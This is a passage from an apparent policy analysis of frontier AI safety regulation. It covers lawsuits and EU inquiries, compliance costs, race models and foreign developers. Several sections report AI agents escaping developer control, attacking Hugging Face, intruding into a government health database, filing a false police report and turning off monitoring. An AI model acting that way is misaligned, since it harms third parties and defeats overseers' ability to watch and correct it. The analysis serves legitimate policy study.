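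The complaint shows that a disclosure floor can help detect violations. The Midas Project had no inspectors inside OpenAI, but it could compare the company's published promises with its report on the model. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called a possible violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets". The complaint also shows how hard a violation is to prove when the company has written its own rules and judges whether a model has the ability that triggers them. A developer can therefore protect itself from fines by making vague promises or by making few.

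### California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack

California took its largest step against a frontier developer on November 16, when Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part in the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days and reached five customer datasets. Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight.

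OpenAI's own monitoring did not alert the company to the attack, and OpenAI says it learned of it days later from Hugging Face. The state also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal analysis on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, cites safety experts' finding that OpenAI's team had noticed unusual communications as early as May but let training continue. If a company can miss an attack by hundreds of its own agents, an outside inspector who visits once a year will probably miss smaller violations.

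The state had trouble getting information even after the attack became public. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The attorney general served a subpoena on 30 September and alleges that OpenAI answered with blog posts, other public information and heavily edited copies of a few dozen messages. These are the state's allegations, and no court has decided the case.

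OpenAI responded that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI company had identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. The objection is partly fair, since Anthropic and Google have reported similar incidents. Action against one developer also does little to reassure it that its rivals will have to be as careful.

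The lawsuit came nearly four months after OpenAI announced the attack on 21 July. That is quick for a complex case, but long enough for a frontier developer to release a new model, and a judgment could take years.

The complaint's first page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Those laws are broader than SB 53 and let the state seek court orders and the surrender of profits. An unfair competition claim can also rest on a violation of another statute, so the state could still base part of its case on SB 53.

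The penalty under the unfair competition law is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once against each of the two OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000. If it counted a million misled customers instead, one defendant could owe $2.5 billion. A company may worry more about that uncertainty than about SB 53's fixed maximum, but a vague threat gives it little idea of how to comply.

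Four days earlier, four advocacy groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, under the same unfair competition law. They want the court to stop the companies from developing new models, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). An order against all five would work like a speed rule, but it would be difficult to persuade a judge to impose one because no statute limits how fast AI companies may advance.

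In June, the Florida Attorney General sued both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the safety of ChatGPT, seeking penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). Personal liability could deter an executive who would treat a company fine as a business expense. But this case concerns a product already on sale, so it would set only an indirect precedent for cases about dangerous testing.

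### Incidents that came to light late

The advocacy groups' case, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), lists other incidents, including an agent's intrusion into an Australian government health database in June and a false report that an Anthropic model submitted to the Philadelphia police in July. The Australian government learned of the intrusion only in September, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and disclosing the false report unacceptable.

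Short reporting deadlines might not have prevented these delays. SB 53's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that monitors its models poorly can take months to discover one and still meet the deadline. Companies that monitor more closely will also have more incidents to report, which could make them appear less safe than careless rivals. A regulator could reduce these problems by requiring a minimum level of monitoring and punishing companies more heavily for failing to monitor than for incidents they promptly report.

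### The European inquiries

The European Commission was discussing the incidents with OpenAI and Anthropic by 1 August, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). On 2 August, the Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. In late August, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen confirmed that the AI Office had sent formal requests for information to leading developers. 虎嗅网 counted more than 30 recipients.

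OpenAI and Anthropic then received requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient. On 9 October, the European Commission also called a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss models that had escaped control.

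As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission might open formal investigations that month or in January. Although it has stronger powers than California, the Commission had not acted faster. It had spent four months gathering information without opening a formal case, even though the companies had publicly admitted the incidents.

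A further question is whether the AI Act covers these incidents at all. The argument that it does not has three steps, which 虎嗅网 sets out:

1. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model leaves out models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.
2. A "provider" is a company that places such a model on the market.
3. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time.

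On this reading, a developer's duties to evaluate a model, secure it and report serious incidents begin only when it releases the model. OpenAI could therefore test a dangerous prototype without any of these duties, as long as it never offered the prototype to Europeans.

Other lawyers disagree. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may cover models that a company never releases. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack, but that similar incidents in future may not have to be reported. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the Commission's inquiries told Bloomberg the incidents could count as failures to assess risk during internal research.

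The broader reading fits the Act's purpose better, because a company can hardly assess a model's risks before release without testing it, and the summer's incidents happened during tests. But the Act explicitly excludes research, and courts tend to be cautious about fining companies under unclear rules. If the narrower reading prevails, the EU's floor will cover only the models that companies sell, and not the unreleased ones they use to get ahead of each other.

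## Compliance costs and the number of AI developers

Tests, audits and security cost a developer money even if inspectors never find a violation. A safety floor can therefore change how many companies develop AI as well as how carefully they do it. If the cost drives some of them out, the race may ease mainly because fewer companies are competing, rather than because of the safety standard itself.

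### How a fixed cost limits entry

A fixed cost stays the same however much a firm sells. Training a model is one example, and paying for an audit of it is another. Suppose that n equal firms sell the same product, production is otherwise free, and the price is 10 minus the industry's total output. When each firm chooses the output that earns it the most, each sells 10/(n + 1) units at a price of 10/(n + 1). Before fixed costs, each firm therefore earns

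100/(n + 1)².

With a fixed cost of 1, the market supports nine firms, each earning just enough to cover that cost. A tenth firm would push each firm's earnings down to 0.83. Raising the fixed cost to 4 reduces the number of firms the market can support to four and raises the price from 1 to 2.

The four remaining firms gain from the higher cost if it falls mainly on newcomers. If they bear it too, they gain nothing, because each earns 4 and spends 4. Suppose four firms already meet a new law's requirements, so their fixed cost stays at 1, while a newcomer would have to pay 4. A fifth firm would earn only 2.78, less than its cost, so it stays out and the four keep a profit of 3 each. Without the law, five more firms would have entered, and competition would have eliminated that profit.

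### Apps and cement plants

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts how companies use personal information, took effect in May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. More than a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate of new releases then fell by 47.2 percent. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell almost as much, so the law also discouraged apps that people wanted.

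Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google itself had probably removed many of the apps. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to meet newer technical requirements, and the number of apps in its store began to drop more than a month before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store had no similar drop.

This is a strong objection to blaming the GDPR for the whole loss. But Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German developers. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. Google's purge does not explain those decisions, so the law probably reduced the number of apps, though by less than the headline figure.

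Cement is closer to frontier AI in that only a few companies compete and each plant costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Ryan (2012), in *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry*, studied American cement makers before and after the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act. The amendments required existing plants to obtain operating permits and new plants to undergo an extra environmental certification. Ryan counted 15 entries into regional markets in the decade before 1990 and four in the years after. Ryan inferred from the firms' behaviour that the average cost of entry had risen by 22 percent, from about $183 million to $223 million.

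Ryan then simulated a typical regional market that started with two firms and had room for four. The higher entry cost reduced the time the market had four firms by 40 percent. Customers paid slightly more, and the largest established firm's profit rose by 6 percent. An estimate that counted only the cost of permits and equipment would have shown this firm losing money.

However, Ryan had no similar industry not covered by the law to use for comparison. The industry expected certification to add $5 million to $10 million to the cost of a new plant, but the inferred increase is about $40 million, at least four times as much. Delay and legal uncertainty might account for the difference, but so might other changes after 1990. The figures also leave out the benefits of cleaner air.

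### Drugs and medical devices

The standards for new drugs cost much more to meet. *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* (Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues, 2025) estimates a median development cost of $708 million for 38 drugs that the FDA approved in 2019, including the cost of failed projects and the return that investors could have earned elsewhere. The application fee is less than 1 percent of that, at $4.6 million for fiscal 2027 according to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* page. Most of the money goes to research and trials, some of which companies would pay for even if no law required them.

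Large drug companies have an advantage in running clinical trials. Mulcahy and colleagues examined 268 drug developers and found that 20 of them accounted for four fifths of all trial activity in 2019. Smaller companies paid about 38 percent more for each month a patient spent in a trial, although they may have run different kinds of trial. *Regulation and Firm Size* (Thomas 1990) compared American drug firms with British ones and found that FDA rules had severely reduced the research productivity of small American firms. The largest firms apparently benefited because they faced less competition.

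Some small companies can still meet high compliance costs. *Research and development investments for biologics independently developed by US biotechnology startups* (Odouard, Kang and colleagues, 2025) found nine start-ups that took 13 drugs to approval without selling the company or licensing the drug. They raised a median of $304 million per approved drug. This shows that a newcomer can pay for an expensive approval if investors expect a large enough reward, though the study covered only successes and can't show how many start-ups gave up. Airlines are another counterexample, since the number of large jet carriers more than doubled after 1978 while the FAA continued to regulate safety.

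The best evidence that approval rules keep firms out comes from medical devices. The FDA puts them in three classes, and the highest, Class III, usually requires clinical evidence. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers 2025) compared device types that the FDA moved to a lower class with similar types that it did not move. Entry by firms that had never submitted a device rose by 600 percent after moves from Class III to Class II, and by 72 percent after moves from Class II to Class I, the least regulated class.

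These percentages start from very low numbers. Fiedler notes in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”* that after moves from Class III to Class II, the number of new devices per year rose by 2.3 from a base of 0.5, with roughly 30 percent from new entrants.

Rogers found no significant rise in serious injuries and other severe events after the first kind of move, though Fiedler considers those results mixed and somewhat noisy. After the second kind, Rogers found a fall. Rogers argues that companies lost a legal defence when they no longer needed FDA clearance, so they had more to fear from lawsuits. The improvement was concentrated among larger firms, which can't escape a large claim as easily by going bankrupt. It was also greatest for mature devices, whose faults were already well known. Frontier AI's faults are not yet well known, and a catastrophe could cause more damage than any developer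 could pay for, so the device results are a poor argument for dropping tests of its worst dangers.

### What compliance costs an AI developer

Official estimates of what AI rules cost mostly cover companies other than AI developers. The European Commission estimated in 2021 that a company using AI in high-risk applications would pay about €330,000 for a quality management system and €20,000 to €30,000 for technical documentation. California has estimated the cost of its privacy rules on risk assessments and automated decisions, and AEI, a Washington think tank, treats that estimate as a lower bound for what AI regulation might cost elsewhere.

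The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) covers models closer to the frontier. It estimates the cost of complying with the strictest draft of the EU's rules for general-purpose models then under negotiation. Its assumptions are deliberately high, with each model needing five extra staff for at least three months, outside evaluators, and €360,000 of documentation and quality management. The estimated total rises from about €0.8 million for a model trained with 10^24 operations to €1.4 million for one trained with 10^26, while the investment needed to build the model rises more than thirtyfold.

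That investment includes the cost of buying the chips, so compliance looks cheap by comparison. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* puts the cost of training a model with 10^26 operations at roughly $100 million in 2023. The last column below scales that figure to each model's size and adds The Future Society's €41 million for staff, counting one euro as one dollar.

| Developer | Training operations | Compliance cost per model | Share of cost if it buys its chips | Share if it rents computing power |
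|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratory | 10^26 | €1.4 million | 0.07% | 1.0% |
| Smaller laboratory | 10^25 | €1.0 million | 0.42% | 1.9% |
| Publisher of a small open-weight model | 10^24 | €0.8 million | 1.34% | 1.9% |

On either basis, tests and paperwork are a small part of the cost of a model. In the entry example, a 2 percent increase in the fixed cost would remove only the ninth firm, which was just breaking even. For leading laboratories, that share is probably shrinking as their models become more expensive. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts the cost of current frontier training programmes in the hundreds of millions of dollars and cites projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model for late 2027.

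Another proposal would require laboratories to release small versions of their models for outside safety research. *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) estimates that this would cost 0.2 percent of what it costs to train a frontier model, after doubling the estimate to allow for staff.

A strict floor could cost much more than these estimates. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends audits that cover a company's security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions, with auditors given deep access to confidential information. The Future Society's estimate of €100,000 to €410,000 per model was for outside evaluation with a narrower scope.

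The Future Society also left out the cost of protecting model weights from theft. Suppose this protection costs €20 million per model, an invented figure. The leading laboratory's costs would rise by 1 percent if it buys its chips, or 14 percent if it rents computing power. The smaller laboratory's costs would rise by 9 percent if it buys, or 39 percent if it rents. In the entry example, a 39 percent increase for every firm would reduce the number of firms from nine to seven.

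Waiting for approval may be the largest cost. A laboratory that expects to earn €500 million a year from a new model, and has nothing else to sell, loses about €42 million for every month of review. That is more than 40 times the smaller laboratory's compliance cost in the table. A leading laboratory, however, can keep selling its previous model during the review.

AI itself may make compliance cheaper. *Automated Compliance* expects AI systems to take over many tests and reports, and suggests that some rules should take effect only once AI can do this work at low cost. Cheaper compliance would reduce the advantage of large companies, but automation would not shorten a mandatory waiting period or guard a data centre. Automating all the monitoring would also be risky, since OpenAI's agents have been able to turn monitoring off.

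### Why open-weight publishers are a special case

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run. Its publisher pays about as much for a test as a closed laboratory would for a similar model, but may find the test harder to pass. Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, so the publisher has to show that the model is acceptably safe without them, whereas a closed laboratory can block dangerous requests on its own servers.

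Some common duties are also poorly suited to open-weight models. A publisher can't withdraw copies people have already downloaded, and it may not know how they use them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that developers may lack information about the effects of their models, especially open ones, and that regulators may need other ways to monitor the market. A permanent duty to keep weights secret would ban open-weight publishing.

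The same rule can therefore add a modest expense for a closed laboratory but put an open-weight publisher out of business. This difference alone does not make the rule unfair, since a dangerous model that nobody can recall may justify a stricter test. But the regulator should then show that the particular model is dangerous.

### Exempting small companies

The $500 million revenue threshold in the three American state laws removes the burden from smaller companies, for which it would be heaviest. If audits, tests and security cost $25 million a year, a company with $50 million in annual revenue would spend half of it on compliance. The share would be 5 percent for a company with $500 million in revenue and 0.04 percent for Anthropic, at its recent revenue rate of $68 billion a year.

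A revenue threshold can also discourage growth. Suppose a company earns a profit of 20 cents on each extra dollar of sales. After crossing a $500 million threshold, it needs another $125 million in revenue to recover the $25 million compliance cost. This would matter to a company that grows slowly. But Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold in a year, and at that rate a company would get from $500 million to $625 million in about a month.

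The more serious problem is that exempt companies can build influential models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warned that thresholds based on a developer's size could miss important companies, and gave the example of DeepSeek, a small Chinese developer with an influential model. Thresholds based on computing power can also miss important models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites the smaller models in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, which people can run on their own machines and which may fall below the threshold for the EU's main safety duties.

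Exempting small developers keeps more competitors in the market by letting some of them stay below the safety floor. Governments could avoid this by applying the floor to every developer of a dangerous model and paying for small developers' tests. Taxpayers would then bear the cost of keeping those developers in the market, and governments would need a way to decide which models were dangerous enough to test.

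### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets rules that serve its interests instead of the public's. Fortune (2026) reports that David Sacks accused Amodei of using fear of AI to get strict rules that only Anthropic could easily follow. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) describes a similar charge after both companies warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models, which compete with their own. Provos' *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* (2026) adds that a licensing system would bind law-abiding American companies while open-weight capabilities spread outside its control.

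Defenders of common rules reply that holding competitors to the same rules removes the pressure to skimp on safety. Anthropic also pointed out in 2025 that SB 53 exempts start-ups and smaller companies.

Leading companies already follow many of the rules. To supporters, this makes the rules look reasonable, and making the practices mandatory stops these companies from abandoning them later. Critics can reply that the rules therefore cost these companies little, while a new competitor would have to pay in full, as in the example of the four firms that keep a profit of 3 each. Whether it is fair to accuse leading companies of using the rules to limit competition depends mostly on how much newcomers would have to pay, which is easier to estimate than anyone's motives.

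The argument that compliance costs reduce the number of AI developers is weak for disclosure laws, which cost little and exempt small companies. It is stronger for release standards that require long reviews and for security rules that cost every company the same amount. The revenue and spending thresholds in Anthropic's June 2026 proposal would exempt most start-ups, but perhaps not the mid-sized companies most likely to challenge the leaders.

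In August 2026, smaller laboratories complained about access to the government. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies at the White House the same week, and that the companies agreed there to the unpublished federal testing framework. According to one source, only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework.

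The framework apparently left out open-weight models. Some thought this would help companies trying to catch up, since they would face fewer obstacles. Others feared that customers would prefer closed models with the government's apparent approval, and companies working with open weights didn't know whether they could submit a model. An unpublished standard can therefore favour established companies even if compliance costs nothing. Publishing the criteria and letting any developer apply would address much of this complaint.

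The bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in October 2026 does not fit the usual charge that AI companies support safety rules to shut out rivals. A company with that aim would be expected to ask for demanding rules, but safety advocates attacked this bill as too weak. Its self-certified evaluators would probably be cheap, which would help newcomers too. The bill could still have served Anthropic's interests by keeping its own costs low and reducing the demand for a stricter law. That would also be a form of capture, but it would weaken the mandatory safety requirements rather than reduce the number of developers.

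### Fewer developers with more power

A safety floor that drives out competitors can look more effective than it is. In the race model with µ and e at 1 and no team knowing anyone's capability, the risk of disaster is 89 percent with nine teams and 75 percent with four. A law that raised costs enough to remove five teams, but required no real improvement in safety, would reduce the risk by 14 percentage points. The risk would still depend on the number of teams as much as before, so it would rise again if cheaper training let new teams enter. A binding floor of 0.5 would keep the risk at 50 percent with either four or nine teams.

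Having fewer developers also reduces total risk. If each developer has an independent 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, going from nine developers to four lowers the chance of at least one disaster from 8.6 to 3.9 percent. Some people might accept higher prices for that reduction. But this is a reason to limit the number of developers, and a government that wanted to do so could choose them openly instead of leaving the market to those that can afford to comply.

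If compliance costs reduced the number of AI developers, the remaining companies would have more power over their customers and the government. In the entry example, four firms charge twice as much as nine. A regulator may also hesitate to block one of only four suppliers if hospitals, banks and the armed forces depend on it, as the cisplatin shortage showed for medicines. With fewer companies, the safety floor could therefore be weaker, because the regulator would find it harder to punish any of them. Even two companies can compete hard enough to damage safety, as Boeing and Airbus show.

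## National rules and developers outside their reach

A national safety floor binds only the developers that a government can reach. If a foreign rival can ignore it, a strict floor may give the lead to a company with no floor. How strict a government can be without losing the lead therefore depends partly on how far ahead its own developers are.

### A race with one unregulated rival

The following example, worked out here from the assumptions of Armstrong and colleagues' race model, shows this with three teams. Every team knows the others' capabilities, enmity (e) is 1, and the team with the highest score (capability minus safety) wins, as before. Two home teams have capabilities of 1.00 and 0.95, and a foreign team has 0.60.

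Without a floor, the second home team could drop all its precautions and score 0.95. To avoid falling behind, the leader must therefore limit its safety level to 0.05, which leaves a 95 percent risk of disaster. The foreign team is too weak to affect this result.

Now suppose home law requires a safety level of at least 0.35. The second home team can then score at most 0.60, the same maximum as the foreign team. The leader can raise its safety to 0.40 and stay in front, so the risk falls to 60 percent. But if the law requires 0.50, the leader can score at most 0.50. The foreign team then wins with a safety level just under 0.10, and the risk is about 90 percent.

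| Floor | Winner | Winner's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Home leader | 0.05 | 95% |
| 0.20 on home teams | Home leader | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.35 on home teams | Home leader | 0.40 | 60% |
| 0.41 on home teams | Foreign team | 0.01 | 99% |
| 0.50 on home teams | Foreign team | 0.10 | 90% |
| 0.50 on all three teams | Home leader | 0.55 | 45% |

A home floor can help up to 0.40, which is the home leader's lead over the foreign team. A floor slightly above that does the most damage, because the foreign team can win only by dropping nearly all its precautions. Stricter floors look less harmful because they let the foreign team take more precautions and still win, but this depends on there being only one foreign team. A second one with a capability of 0.60 would force the first to drop all its precautions, and a home floor of 0.50 would then lead to certain disaster.

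In a real race, a slightly higher score would not guarantee victory, so the odds would shift gradually towards the foreign team as the floor rose. The lead can also shrink over time. If a law delays each new model by two months more than a foreign rival's, a developer that starts seven months ahead will be behind after four models.

### How far Chinese developers trail

The strongest developers outside the United States are Chinese. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that American companies had built every model at the frontier of its capability index since 2023. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

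The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has found similar gaps by comparing Chinese models with earlier American ones. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, which the Beijing company released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In cyber ability, it was similar to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In April 2026, CAISI had estimated that another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind the frontier.

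Some reports make the gap sound much smaller. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford's AI Index put the best American and Chinese models 2.7 percent apart, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put the gap at around 3 percent. Small differences in scores can hide large differences in ability when a test is too easy. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 percent on a mathematics test and Claude Mythos Preview scored 99.5 percent. On an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and Claude Mythos Preview scored 80 percent.

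The choice of test also affects estimates of the gap in months. *How far behind are open models?* found that models with downloadable weights were 8 to 10 months behind on private tests but 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Developers can prepare for a public test, so the longer estimate is probably closer to the real gap.

A model behind the frontier can still be dangerous. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Kimi K3, a July 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once somebody gave it access.

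Most of these estimates put the American lead at four to ten months. A few weeks of testing before release would fit within that lead, but Gan's speed rule, which lengthened the takeoff period from 18 months to 69, would not unless Chinese developers slowed down too.

Developers outside the reach of national rules might slow down somewhat even without an agreement. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that governments should ask what the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They separate what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, staff and data from what they get from the United States. The latter includes smuggled chips, espionage and distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers.

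Suppose American developers are seven months ahead, and both countries advance at the same speed until the Americans halve theirs. If Chinese progress doesn't depend on American work, the gap closes in 14 months. If 40 percent of it comes from American work, and that part also slows by half, the gap closes in about 23 months. These shares are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. But distillation happens on a large scale. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) cites Anthropic's account of campaigns in which three Chinese companies used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

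A safety floor that requires strong security could therefore protect the lead instead of using it up. Stopping theft and distillation costs money, but it slows foreign developers more than domestic ones.

### When anyone can download the model

Many leading Chinese models have open weights. An American law can stop an American company from releasing a dangerous model, but it cannot recall a similar one that people have already downloaded from abroad.

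Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, found that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones in cyber ability, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at 6 to 7 months, so it may have stopped shrinking. On these figures, keeping a dangerous closed model off the market would delay the spread of its cyber abilities by roughly half a year. Defenders could use that time to find and repair weaknesses, provided they had access to the closed model.

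The delay does not help when security fixes reach users too slowly. Epoch AI also found that GLM-5.3, a later model from Z.ai, could use Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

Foreign models also have weaker safeguards at release. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests but did not refuse to develop an attack in any of ten longer tasks. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's requests but usually complied when the testers asked again. A long simulated attack cost about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and about $85 with Claude Opus.

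Banning such models would also hurt defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

### What China requires of its own developers

Chinese developers face legal requirements, unlike the foreign team in the worked case, which could cut its safety to zero. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, cover services that companies offer to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities.

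A Chinese technical standard from 2024 set out how to do the assessment. A company draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions it should not answer. China therefore had a published pass mark, which the laws in California, New York and Illinois lack.

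The pass mark mostly concerns the content a model generates. The standard lists 31 risks, including discrimination, breaches of privacy or copyright, and inciting people to overthrow the state. A model could pass and still be able to help with a cyberattack, as the tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 suggest. The 2023 measures also exempt research and internal use that don't provide a service to the Chinese public, so they leave out much of the work in which developers race.

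Chinese authorities have paid more attention to catastrophic risks since then. A September 2025 governance framework from a national standards committee covers loss of control and AI help with weapons, but it is guidance that companies can ignore. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state in general terms to stronger monitoring of AI risks.

Chinese safety rules would help American regulators too if they covered the same dangers. In the worked case, if foreign law held the foreign team's safety at 0.10, that team could score no more than 0.50. The home government could then raise its own floor as high as 0.50 without losing the race.

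### Ways to extend a floor

Governments can regulate some foreign developers by setting conditions on access to domestic markets. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. A foreign company must appoint a representative in the EU, who keeps its documents available to regulators and answers their questions. Open-weight publishers are exempt from this duty unless their models pose systemic risk. China's 2023 measures let the authorities have foreign services blocked if they break Chinese rules.

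A foreign developer will comply with European rules if the European market is worth more to it than the cost of compliance. If compliance costs €50 million a year, a company that makes €500 million in Europe will pay, and one that makes €20 million will leave. A developer can also release a model at home first and bring it to Europe after completing the tests. It then loses some European sales but does not fall behind its competitors in development. A developer that releases its model weights for free may have no European income to lose.

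Rules for businesses that host or use models could fill part of this gap. A government could forbid cloud companies to host untested powerful models, and forbid banks and hospitals to use them. Somebody other than the foreign developer might then have to pay for the tests. Such rules would cover most commercial use, but they would not stop a criminal from running a model on private computers. Cloud companies can also help a government see what foreign developers are doing. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report when those customers trained powerful models.

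Export controls on chips try to widen the lead and do not require anyone to be careful. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, said that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools is the most significant of the factors in the gap that governments can control. A larger lead makes the race safer only if the government uses it to demand more safety. In the worked case, suppose export controls reduce the foreign team's capability from 0.60 to 0.50. If the home floor stays at 0.35, the risk remains 60 percent, because the home leader still has to stay ahead of its home rival. If the government raises the floor to 0.45, the risk falls to 50 percent.

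Anthropic would benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, but others also see computing power as a large part of the American lead. Arbel and Tokson agree that this was true until late 2024, when OpenAI's o1 showed that a model could improve by reasoning for longer before answering. They argue that this shifted competition towards better methods, which Chinese developers could develop with fewer chips. DeepSeek released a comparable model four months after o1.

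Countries can also recognise each other's tests, so developers do not have to repeat them in every market. Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies with compatible standards, which would share chips and deny them to outsiders. Other countries could join if they met the standards. Access to chips could then reward safety, which a simple export ban does not do. But recognition can spread one regulator's mistakes. For example, other countries relied on the FAA's work when they approved the Boeing 737 MAX.

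A treaty could bind every developer. In the worked case, a floor of 0.50 on all three teams cuts the risk to 45 percent, half of what it is when the same floor applies only to home teams. Each government would need a way to check that the others enforced the treaty, which is harder with software than with missiles, because missiles can be counted.

### Foreign airlines and foreign ships

Countries have long applied safety standards to aircraft and ships that they do not license. In January 1990, a plane flown by the Colombian airline Avianca ran out of fuel and crashed near New York, killing 73 people. Two years later, the FAA began to rate foreign aviation authorities. It checks whether each authority meets international standards for overseeing its airlines, but does not grade individual airlines. If an authority fails, its country's airlines can keep their existing flights to the United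 States but cannot add new ones, and American airlines cannot sell seats on those flights under their own codes.

These restrictions have moved governments to act. The FAA downgraded India in January 2014, partly because it had too few inspectors. India approved the hiring of 75 more and recovered its rating in April 2015. Mexico lost its top rating in May 2021 and regained it in September 2023, after changing its aviation law. In the meantime, Mexican airlines could not add flights between the two countries, though American ones could. These cases show that access to a valuable market can change how a foreign regulator works, but not how many accidents the ratings prevented.

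Shipowners are less closely tied to their regulators, because they can register a ship in almost any country and some countries compete for registrations by demanding little of owners. In 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a tanker registered in Liberia, ran aground off Brittany and spilled its whole cargo of oil. In 1982 fourteen European maritime authorities agreed, in the Paris Memorandum, to inspect foreign ships in their ports under a common system.

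1. Inspectors choose ships partly by their record and the record of the country where they are registered.
2. They check the ship against international conventions. A ship from a country that has not signed a convention gets no easier treatment.
3. If they find serious defects, they can hold the ship in port until the owner repairs them.
4. Ships that inspectors detain repeatedly can lose access to ports throughout the region.

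The share of inspections that ended in detention fell from about 9 percent in 2000 to about 3 percent in 2019. Newer ships and changes in how inspectors choose ships explain some of the fall, so the fall does not measure the effect of the inspections alone. Even so, the system works without the consent of the country that registered the ship, and because ports share records, an owner cannot escape by sailing to the next one.

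A government can block a hosted AI service until it passes an inspection, somewhat as it can hold a foreign ship in port. It cannot do this with open weights, because anyone can copy them without going through a border check. Aviation and shipping inspectors enforce international standards that most countries had already agreed to. Frontier AI has no such standard, so a government that inspected foreign models would be imposing its own rules, which other countries might see as protectionism.

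### The talks between Trump and Xi

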